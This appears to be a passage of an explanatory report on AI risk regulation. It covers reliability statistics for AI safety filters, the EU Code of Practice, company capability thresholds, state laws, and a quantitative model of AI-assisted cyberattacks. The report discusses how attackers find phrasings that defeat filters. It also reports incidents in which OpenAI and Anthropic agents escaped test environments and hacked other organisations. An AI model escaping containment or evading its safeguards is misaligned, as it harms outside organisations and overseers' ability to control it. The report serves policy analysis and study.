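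The long-standing objection is that following a careful process does not measure how often a system will fail. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the aviation approach as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some readers thought this a caricature, but in 2011 the two still found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 could not agree on what a safety integrity level implied about a finished system. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing for level 4 software while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate reliability that high.

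A good track record gives little assurance when the target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. If a company's method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next project succeeds, which leaves about an 8% chance that it fails.

Defenders of process rules have used the same arguments in their favour, saying it makes no sense to demand a measurement of the failure rate if nobody can measure it. Littlewood and Strigini answer that choosing between two sets of practices still means asking which one leads to fewer accidents, and industry has collected little evidence on this. Careful development probably does reduce failures, but a regulator can't work out a failure rate from it.

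### The same arithmetic for AI

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions past an AI system's filter, and none succeeds. The upper bound on the success rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If people then make ten million such attempts, the test result is consistent with up to 10,000 successes.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can copy a model and test the copies in parallel. Lowering the bound to one in ten million takes 30 million attempts without a failure, which 1,000 copies would finish in three and a half days at ten seconds per attempt. Butler and Finelli allowed for cases like this, where testing is fast enough to be practical. In their calculations, a control system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a day needs only 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth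 of a second.

However, somebody has to judge 30 million answers. Littlewood and Strigini had also noticed by 2011 that, as computers got faster, the length of a test of ordinary software mattered less and the reliability of whatever checked the results mattered more. In AI tests, the checker is often another model. If it misses half of the successful attacks, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

The attempts also have to be independent. If testers produced their 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 basic tricks, the result may be little more informative than 30 trials, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/30, or 10%.

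Even with a perfect checker and independent attempts, the bound would be too optimistic, because it holds only if future attempts resemble the tested ones. Littlewood and Strigini make this a condition of any reliability estimate. It is hard to meet even when users are honest, and harder with attackers, because they choose their inputs, while an aircraft's software encounters unusual weather by chance.

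A phrasing that always defeats the filter might turn up only once in a million random test prompts. A test of 3,000 prompts would have a 99.7% chance of missing it. If an attacker then found it and posted it online, and just 1% of the ten million later attempts copied it, 100,000 of them would succeed, ten times as many as the bound allowed. A larger random test is an inefficient remedy. Expert testers who search for weaknesses as attackers do are more likely to find the phrasing, but their attempts are not a random sample, so the bound does not apply if they find nothing.

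The developer can block the phrasing after learning of it. But a fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. The old filter's test record therefore does not automatically apply to the patched one. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure does not cover deliberate attacks, because the JAA excluded sabotage from the events that designers had to consider.

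The number itself could not transfer to AI because it rests on millions of flight hours of accident data and on a rough list of things that can go wrong, and general-purpose AI has neither. Aircraft makers also change proven designs in small steps, so experience with one aircraft is a better guide to the next than experience with one AI system is.

The single-failure rule looks more promising. A standard could require developers to assume that any one safeguard has failed, whatever its test results, and to show that the others still prevent a catastrophe. This rule doesn't rely on probabilities that attackers could make obsolete, although a single trick that defeats several safeguards would still defeat its purpose. The rule on hidden failures could transfer too. If someone switched off a monitor by mistake, regular checks would limit how long this went unnoticed.

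British nuclear regulators offer another model. According to Littlewood and Strigini, their guidance did not allow a plant's safety analysis to assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the developer's evidence. Plants that needed greater reliability had to add separate safety systems. An AI standard could similarly cap the reliability that a developer may claim for a filter, though the cap would have to be lower because attackers adapt. The cap would also need defending as reliability requirements rise. By 2011, the protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement 100 times stricter than Sizewell B's two decades earlier.

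Aviation's process rules could transfer to AI only in part. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI developers mostly base their case for a model's safety on tests of the finished model. The paper argues that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests. It calls for AI developers to consider hazards just as early, for example when choosing training data. This would probably reduce some risks. But even after decades of service experience, aviation's process rules do not yield a failure rate, and there is even less evidence about which practices work for AI.

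### Recognising another country's certificate

Airliners cross borders, so countries need to trust each other's safety checks. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state recognises another's certificate of airworthiness if the rules behind it meet agreed international minimums. For a new type of aircraft, the regulator in the manufacturer's country does most of the checks, and foreign regulators then validate its certificate without repeating them all.

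This works best when the rules match. Where American and European rules differ, a manufacturer has to satisfy both or persuade a regulator that its design is just as safe. Aligning the rules has been slow. An FAA advisory group began work on the system safety rules in 1996, EASA adopted the group's recommendations in 2003, and the FAA did not complete its own revision until 2024.

By then the two sides had long used the same number, and much of the argument was about wording. Canada's regulator wanted any failure that kills someone to count as catastrophic. The FAA refused, partly because the European definition of a hazardous failure allows for a few deaths. Some manufacturers objected that the American definition covered "persons" where the European one covered "occupants", and the FAA replied that EASA already interpreted "occupants" to include people outside the aircraft. At least one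 important difference remains. In a rule on how system failures affect an aircraft's structure, the FAA requires manufacturers to consider every single failure, while the European text exempts single failures that manufacturers can show to be extremely improbable.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX strained the trust that this arrangement depends on. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would react within seconds. As a result, neither the limit of one in a billion nor the ban on catastrophic single failures applied. The FAA had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing's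 own staff, and foreign regulators had relied on the FAA.

The common rules had not prevented the misjudgement of severity, and foreign regulators had accepted the certificate without noticing the error. A government that accepts another country's AI test results would run the same risk unless it can examine the assumptions behind them. After the second crash, China and then EASA grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. EASA insisted on its own review of the redesigned aircraft and cleared it in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not fly it again until January 2023.

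## The EU Code of Practice and the companies' own thresholds

Nuclear and aviation regulators have specified how often a serious failure may happen, but the European Union's AI Act sets no such figure for frontier models. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which arise from a model's advanced abilities and can cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. In July 2025 the European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a procedure that runs from listing the risks to deciding whether to release the model.

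### From a list of risks to a decision

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding software flaws. It first writes a framework that describes how it will assess risks and how much risk it will accept. It has to finish the framework at least two weeks before the release and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

Next, the developer identifies the systemic risks. Every developer's list includes four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer adds any others it finds and writes scenarios for each risk. In one scenario, a criminal gang might use the model to break into hospital computer systems and encrypt their records.

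The developer then models each risk by working out how the scenario would lead from the model's abilities to harm. It draws on tests of the model, including open-ended ones that may turn up unexpected behaviour, and on other information such as past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews. From all this it estimates the probability and severity of the harm.

The developer must judge whether the risk is acceptable using criteria it has already written into its framework. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria are tiers of model capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's present abilities.

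The developer also has to leave a safety margin, for three reasons. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example when someone connects it to better tools. The tests may have missed some of what it can do. And attackers may get round the safeguards or switch them off.

If the risks are acceptable, the developer may go ahead. If not, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add mitigations, and start the process again from risk identification.

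Before the release, the developer must send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and names the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The report must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers draw out its full abilities. This comparison is the closest the Code comes to measuring what safeguards achieve. The developer must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that others can check the developer's interpretation of the scores.

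Monitoring continues after release. Independent evaluators get free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. That limit addresses one weakness of earlier audits, in which some developers could block bad results.

### What the Code leaves open

The Code requires developers to use at least "state of the art" methods to model and estimate risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define these methods and that specialists have not agreed on what they are. Open wording has an advantage because the field changes quickly, and a method named in 2025 might be obsolete by 2027. But if the AI Office considers an estimate poor, it has no reference method to compare it with. Quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks are one candidate, and European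 standards committees may eventually supply others.

A developer may also choose the format of its estimate, which can be a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate form, with or without numbers. For the same hospital scenario, one developer could write "moderate", another "probability: unlikely, impact: high", and a third "a 2–5% chance each year of damage between €1 billion and €10 billion". All three would satisfy the Code, but nobody could tell which developer thinks its model is the most dangerous. Even the third estimate covers average losses from €20 million to €500 million a year, a 25-fold range.

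There are good reasons not to demand a number for every risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the European Code and Californian law, describes the company's method for assessing harmful manipulation as still in its early stages, so a precise probability for that risk would be mostly guesswork.

There is also a gap between the risk estimate and the decision. The developer estimates a probability and a severity, but its tiers describe abilities. It may include risk estimates in the tiers but does not have to. The Code requires the developer to consider its estimate and justify how it uses the tiers, but does not specify how an estimate of, say, 3% a year should affect the decision. In nuclear regulation, by contrast, an analyst can compare a calculated core-damage frequency directly with a limit because both are rates per reactor-year.

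Finally, each developer chooses how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that the developer sets this level in advance, so that it cannot adjust the level to suit a particular release. This protection is limited, because a developer can revise its framework between releases if it keeps a log explaining how and why.

### Who signed, and what the Commission has done

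The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Only a few of them make models advanced enough for the safety and security chapter to apply. Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, and according to TechInformed, a technology news site, no Chinese company was on the early list of signatories. Companies that did not sign must still comply with the law and show in other ways that they do. Signing does not prove compliance, because the Code is only a guide to demonstrating it.

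The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models for testing, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU, so he probably saw the letters themselves. The AI Office required more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data to supply them and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security,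 outside testing and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the office can test a model itself. A Commission official had told Tech Policy Press that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission asked both companies about the incidents in October. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had sent further questions in early November. She said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

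In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies, so it had not yet ruled publicly on whether any developer's risk estimate was good enough.

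It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports was raised by the incidents. Some lawyers think that the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This matters for risk estimates because the Code does not require a full assessment until a model is about to go on sale. During development, it requires only lighter checks unless these reveal a problem, so a model could cause harm before anyone has finished estimating its risk.

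### Why companies use thresholds

The companies' own frameworks predate the Code, and most of them are based on capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how a threshold should work. The developer first decides on the highest risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. It then picks measurable signs of danger and of protection, and links the two. In an invented example, if a model completes half of a set of attack tasks, the developer must pause unless its filters block 99% of harmful requests. The developer should use a risk model to explain why 99% is enough to keep the remaining risk below the accepted maximum.

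In practice, companies mostly publish the threshold without the accepted maximum or the risk model. This is attractive because a developer can test a model's abilities itself before release, but would have to guess how many criminals will use the model and how well hospitals will defend themselves. Companies can also set a threshold for an ability that no model has yet, when any probability would be a guess.

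OpenAI estimates systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", which describe what a model could do or help someone do. The tier thus replaces an estimate of the risk itself. But if the number of criminals using a model grows tenfold while the model stays below a threshold, the risk can grow tenfold without triggering any new safeguard. The risk can also fall while a model stays above a threshold, if software makers fix the flaws it exploits.

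Companies' risk classifications are also hard to compare because their safety margins may differ. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may bring out more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Both practices are prudent, but another company with identical test results might put its model in the lower class because nothing proved that the model had crossed the threshold. The two labels would then reflect different levels of caution about equally capable models.

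### Four definitions of a dangerous cyber ability

Cyber offence shows how much thresholds can differ. The table compares OpenAI's tiers with three other frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework shown here. The last framework is by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

| Framework | Where the line lies for cyber offence | What decides the class |
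|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tier 2 | The model removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | The model's ability |
| OpenAI, tier 3 | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction | The model's ability |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | No formal threshold; the company lists help with sophisticated, destructive attacks as an ability to investigate | Tests and the company's judgement |
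| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | The harm added |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (July 2025) | A yellow line gives early warning, and a red line marks intolerable risk | The ability, the attacker and the setting in which people use the model |

OpenAI would put a model in tier 2 if it could break into most ordinary company networks from start to finish but failed against well-defended systems such as the controls of a power grid. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would have studied such a model further, but no cyber threshold would have obliged it to add safeguards.

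Google DeepMind's answer would depend on an estimate of how much harm the model would add. If criminals could already break into the same networks just as often with existing tools, the added harm might be too small to reach the threshold. Under the Shanghai framework, the model's zone could depend on whether its developer offered it only to vetted security teams or let anyone download it.

Even if the four agreed about what the model can do, they would class it differently because they measure different things. So if a government hears that one company's model is in tier 2 and another's is below that company's critical level, it cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

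Individual definitions also leave room for argument. OpenAI's tier 3 refers to "many" hardened critical systems. If testers try the model on ten such systems and it breaks into four, the definition does not specify whether four is many, or how testers should choose the ten. Developers could make abilities comparable, though not the risks, by agreeing on a list of targets and a required number of successes. They could do this without agreeing on how much risk to accept.

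### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a French non-profit that promotes quantitative risk management for AI. They graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They gave each framework a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and advice on how to improve.

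Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A hypothetical company that copied the best practice found on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
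| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the widest gap, perhaps because companies can copy arrangements such as internal audits from other industries. Analysis and evaluation has the lowest ceiling, so a company that wants to improve its risk estimates has few good examples to copy, even if it studies all its competitors.

Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it tolerates. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions that anyone could check. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified, and their plans against loss of control mostly described research still to be done. Seven of the 12 companies scored nothing for internal audit. Many promises used phrases such as "may consider", so an outsider could not predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had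 kept the promise.

The percentages deserve some caution. The criteria come from a risk management framework by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is also a co-author of the grading, so SaferAI marked the companies against a standard it had helped to create. SaferAI had also helped to write one of the 12 frameworks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they looked for the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and that a company may do more or less than it writes down. A score of 34% therefore doesn't measure how much of its risk a company controls. The specific gaps are more informative than the totals because readers can check the quotations behind them.

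Some of the scores also describe documents that have since changed. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. OpenAI has added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to its older framework and now defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. SaferAI wanted both a severity and a maximum probability, and OpenAI gives only the severity.

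### Catastrophe in Californian and New York law

OpenAI's figure closely follows Californian law. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. An accident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would meet the legal threshold but not OpenAI's figure, which mentions only deaths. However, OpenAI introduces the figure with the word "including", so its definition may be wider.

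New York's legislature first chose a higher threshold than California's. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 70 people and caused little damage would have counted in California but not in New York. Before the act took effect, the governor and the legislature agreed on amendments that replaced this definition with one modelled on California's. The amended act applies from January 2027.

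The common definition makes severity measurable but sets no threshold for likelihood, because "foreseeable" and "material" don't specify a probability. A developer could consider a 1% yearly chance of such an incident immaterial, and a court might disagree.

Because the threshold applies only to single incidents, it also excludes harm that adds up slowly. If criminals used a model to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people in separate frauds, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

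Under the Californian definition, the harm must also come about in one of a few ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack on a chain of hospitals therefore seems to fall outside the definition if a gang directs the model step by step, however many patients die. The European Code covers cyberattacks whether or not a human oversees the model, so a developer that serves both markets has to estimate this risk for the AI Office but may be able to leave it out of its assessment for California.

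California enforces these duties mainly by fining developers that violate their own published frameworks. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, much less than the European maximum. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. It is harder to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" a pause than a promise to pause at a stated test score, so the fine may discourage precise commitments.

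SB 53 follows an approach that its supporters call "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 authors led by Scott Singer, examines what California has to do to make this work. The state has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It also has to strengthen the organisations that test models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have followed the Californian model, so these choices could spread.

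The writers see the law as a way to collect evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. They know the subject well, though some are no longer outsiders. One now works for Anthropic and another for California's Office of Emergency Services. Europe's experience supports their emphasis on checking. If companies don't always know what their agents are doing, as Virkkunen said, officials who read only the companies' reports will miss some incidents.

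### The dispute over marginal risk

California's definition excludes risk from information that a model provides if people can find it in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The baseline is therefore a world without such models, and only the risk that a model adds to it counts.

OpenAI uses a similar baseline for biological and chemical weapons, comparing the help a model gives novices with what they could get from tools available in 2021. Its cyber tiers 2 and 3 have no comparable date. Several frameworks instead use competitors' models as the baseline, so it changes as those models do. In its older framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI said so publicly and kept its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

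The European Code also relaxes some requirements based on how a model compares with others. Developers do not have to meet its requirements against theft if anyone can already download a more capable model, because thieves would gain little from stealing a weaker one. They may skip some outside testing if their model is at least as safe as a reference model that meets certain conditions.

The exemption for weaker models shows why marginal risk appeals to developers. A safeguard that attackers can avoid by switching to another product costs money and may protect nobody. Withdrawing a well-protected model could even increase the danger. In the invented extortion example at the start, if the developer withdraws its protected model and the criminals move to a competitor's unprotected one, yearly damage rises from $22 million to $30 million. A rule based only on the total risk from the developer's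 own model would still favour withdrawing it.

But the reasoning fails when every company uses it. Suppose five companies offer equally capable, unprotected models, and criminals don't care which one they use. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because the criminals would use the other four. Each adds no risk when measured against its competitors, so no company's report would show the 10 million dollars a year of risk that the five add together. Stelling and colleagues worry that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry over time, since the company with the poorest safeguards sets the baseline for the rest.

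Commercial pressure makes this a practical worry. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under its new policy Anthropic would no longer pause development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Each company can reasonably argue that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the market.

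Much of the dispute comes from treating two questions as one. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know what the model would change, given what everyone else is doing, and a comparison with competitors helps to answer that. A government can restrain all the companies at once, so it wants to know how much risk the industry as a whole creates. For that it needs an estimate of total risk, or at least a baseline from before the companies' models existed.

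A baseline fixed in the past becomes harder to use every year. To measure uplift over the tools of 2021, testers need a comparison group that works without modern AI, but search engines and ordinary software now have AI built in. In cyber offence, the targets have also changed. An attack that would have succeeded against a hospital's network in 2021 may fail today because the hospital has replaced its software, possibly after an AI model found flaws in it. The Code's rules for setting tiers do not specify a baseline, so each signatory can choose its own.

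## A risk model for AI-assisted cyberattacks

The European Code requires developers to work out how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, but does not name a method. For cyberattacks, the most detailed candidate comes from SaferAI, the non-profit that graded the companies' frameworks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. For each kind, the second paper estimates the average yearly damage in dollars, first without useful AI and then with AI of a stated ability.

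### Scenarios and stages

The first step is to choose which attacks to model. The team classified attacks by attacker, target and method. It ranked attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute. The scale runs from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). These categories allow 560 combinations. The team narrowed them to nine scenarios by dropping near-duplicates, unrealistic combinations such as amateurs breaking into a well-guarded defence target, and attacks in which it expected AI to make little difference.

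In one of them, a criminal gang in the middle of the scale (OC3) attacks a small company with ransomware. The gang gets in through a flaw in the company's internet-facing software, copies confidential files and encrypts the originals. It then demands money for unlocking the files and for not publishing them.

The second step breaks the scenario into four factors:

*yearly risk = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success*

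The number of attackers and the number of attempts are separate factors because AI can attract new gangs as well as help existing ones work faster.

Murray and colleagues broke down the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 tactics, such as gaining an administrator's rights or moving from one computer to the next. They kept a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. The attack succeeds only if every remaining tactic does, so they multiplied the tactics' probabilities, as along one path of an event tree. Each probability is conditional on the success of the tactic before it.

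Attackers can complete some stages in more than one way. Suppose a gang can get in by deceiving an employee, which works 30% of the time, or by exploiting a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If it can try both, and the two methods fail independently, its chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. If trying one rules out the other, its chance is 30% or 20%, depending on which it picks.

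### The world without AI

In the third step, analysts estimate every factor for attackers who get no real help from AI. The method paper gives these estimates for three stages of the ransomware scenario.

| Stage | Low end | Most likely | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution (running the gang's code on the company's computers) | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's rights) | 25% | 70% | 90% |
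| Collection (gathering files worth stealing) | 75% | 90% | 95% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 31.5% chance of getting through all three stages. The whole attack is less likely to succeed because it has other stages.

The evidence for these figures is thin, and the analysts warned about weak sources for each one. Criminals rarely reveal failed attacks, and companies often don't disclose successful ones. To estimate the figure for execution, the analysts had to rely on surveys of antivirus use and one security company's report that 6% of its alerts concerned suspicious scripts in PowerShell, a Windows tool that intruders often use.

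Murray and colleagues tested their review process by falsifying three of the scenario's twelve probabilities, together with the reasons given for them. They raised execution from 50% to 85%, raised privilege escalation to 90%, and cut collection to 25%. They then sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert and warned him that some values might be false. He questioned all three, and they concluded from this that the process works. But he called the false figure for execution only "probably a little high" and suggested 60%, and they do not report what he thought of the nine true values. The falsified version also cited the same 6% of alerts as evidence for 85% that the original had cited for 50%, so that statistic hardly constrains the estimate.

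Some criminals already use AI, so the "without AI" baseline also needs a definition. In this baseline, any AI that attackers have is too weak to solve even the study's easiest test task. Most of the data came from the preceding two or three years, when this was roughly true.

### From test scores to probabilities

The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The team considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. It chose two whose tasks it could rank by difficulty and that AI had not yet mastered. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. Neither tests how well an AI system deceives people, although several of the nine scenarios depend on deception.

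In the fifth step, experts translate test results into probabilities. They answer questions such as "If this is the hardest task the AI can solve, how likely is the gang to get past this stage?" In the ransomware scenario, ten factors and five tasks of rising difficulty produced 50 such questions. For each one, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two values.

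This kind of structured questioning, called expert elicitation, is common in the nuclear industry. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, and then answered again, without having to reach a consensus.

One scenario can take such a group weeks or months. To reduce the work, the team did not ask about stages that already succeed at least 85% of the time. This rule would exclude the collection stage at its original 90%. The team also used human experts only for the ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions while playing five invented experts, including a leader of teams that attack companies to test their defences. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

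The team produced results for two levels of AI ability: that of the leading systems in October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and that of a future system that masters both benchmarks.

### Combining the estimates

An estimate such as "most likely 50%, but anywhere from 20% to 90%" describes a spread of possible values, and the sixth step carries that spread through to the total. For each probability, a computer fits a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that is highest where the true value seems most likely to lie. Because the curve stays within those limits, the computer never picks an impossible probability. Only two settings control the curve's shape, so the fit is sometimes a compromise. For instance, a beta curve that peaks at exactly 50% is symmetrical, but the range for execution extends further above 50% than below it.

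Numbers of gangs and amounts of damage can exceed 1, so the team used a stretched beta curve for them, the PERT distribution, which has a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. Its average is

*(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6*

Suppose an analyst thinks the most likely number of active gangs is 100, but that it could be anywhere from 50 to 600. The average is then 175, because the highest value is so far above the most likely one.

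To combine the curves, the computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces a difficult calculation with many random draws. It picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the result. Then it starts again. Values near the peak of a curve come up often and those at its edges rarely. Here are three invented draws for the three stages of the ransomware attack:

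| Draw | Execution | Privilege escalation | Collection | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 80% | 88% | 25% |
| 2 | 62% | 55% | 93% | 32% |
| 3 | 81% | 74% | 90% | 54% |

The results recorded over many draws of all the factors show how likely each level of yearly damage is, given the experts' uncertainty. The headline estimate is the average over all draws.

### What the nine risk models showed

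In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk.

| Attack | Attackers' level | Estimated risk compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud by deceptive email | OC1 | Higher (the largest rise) |
| Data theft with bought passwords | OC2 | Higher |
| Stealing passwords and selling them | OC2 | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small company | OC3 | Higher |
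| Ransomware against a large company | OC3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | OC4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | OC4 | Higher |
| Espionage | OC5 | Lower |

The tally is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the team chose scenarios in which it expected AI to help. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor drove the increase in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. The simulated experts' reasons were that more attempts increase the risk of arrest and require equipment the attackers lack.

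Murray and colleagues also looked for signs that AI lets attackers target larger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For infrastructure, the number of attackers targeting large sites grew faster than the number targeting small ones, but the number of successful attacks on large sites grew more slowly.

Part of the apparent fall in risk for espionage and for large companies comes from how the language model's estimates represented uncertainty. The model's answers did include the argument that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. In the invented example with an average of 175 gangs, suppose the model's estimate of the most likely number rises from 100 to 110 with AI, with a range of 80 to 140. The average then drops from 175 to 110, so the estimated risk falls by 37%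 even though the most likely number rose by 10%.

For the ransomware attack on a small company, the team could compare the language model's estimates with those of nine humans. On probabilities, the model's answers differed from the humans' by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. On quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, its estimates were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage are each 70% too low, the total is too low by a factor of 37. In the actual comparison, the humans' estimate of the added risk was in places more than ten times the language model's.

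The human estimates were not clearly right either. One person gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave identical answers for easy and hard tasks. The average total risk from the human estimates lay above the middle half of the simulated results, so a few extreme draws had a large influence on it. The humans became more uncertain as the AI in the question became more capable, which is sensible for systems nobody has seen. The language model's uncertainty did not grow this way, and it sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks, despite the instruction that this AI could also solve all the easier ones.

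Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which stage of an attack to defend first. Before relying on such a comparison, someone would have to check that the ranking does not depend on quirks like the shrinking ranges.

### Measuring a mitigation

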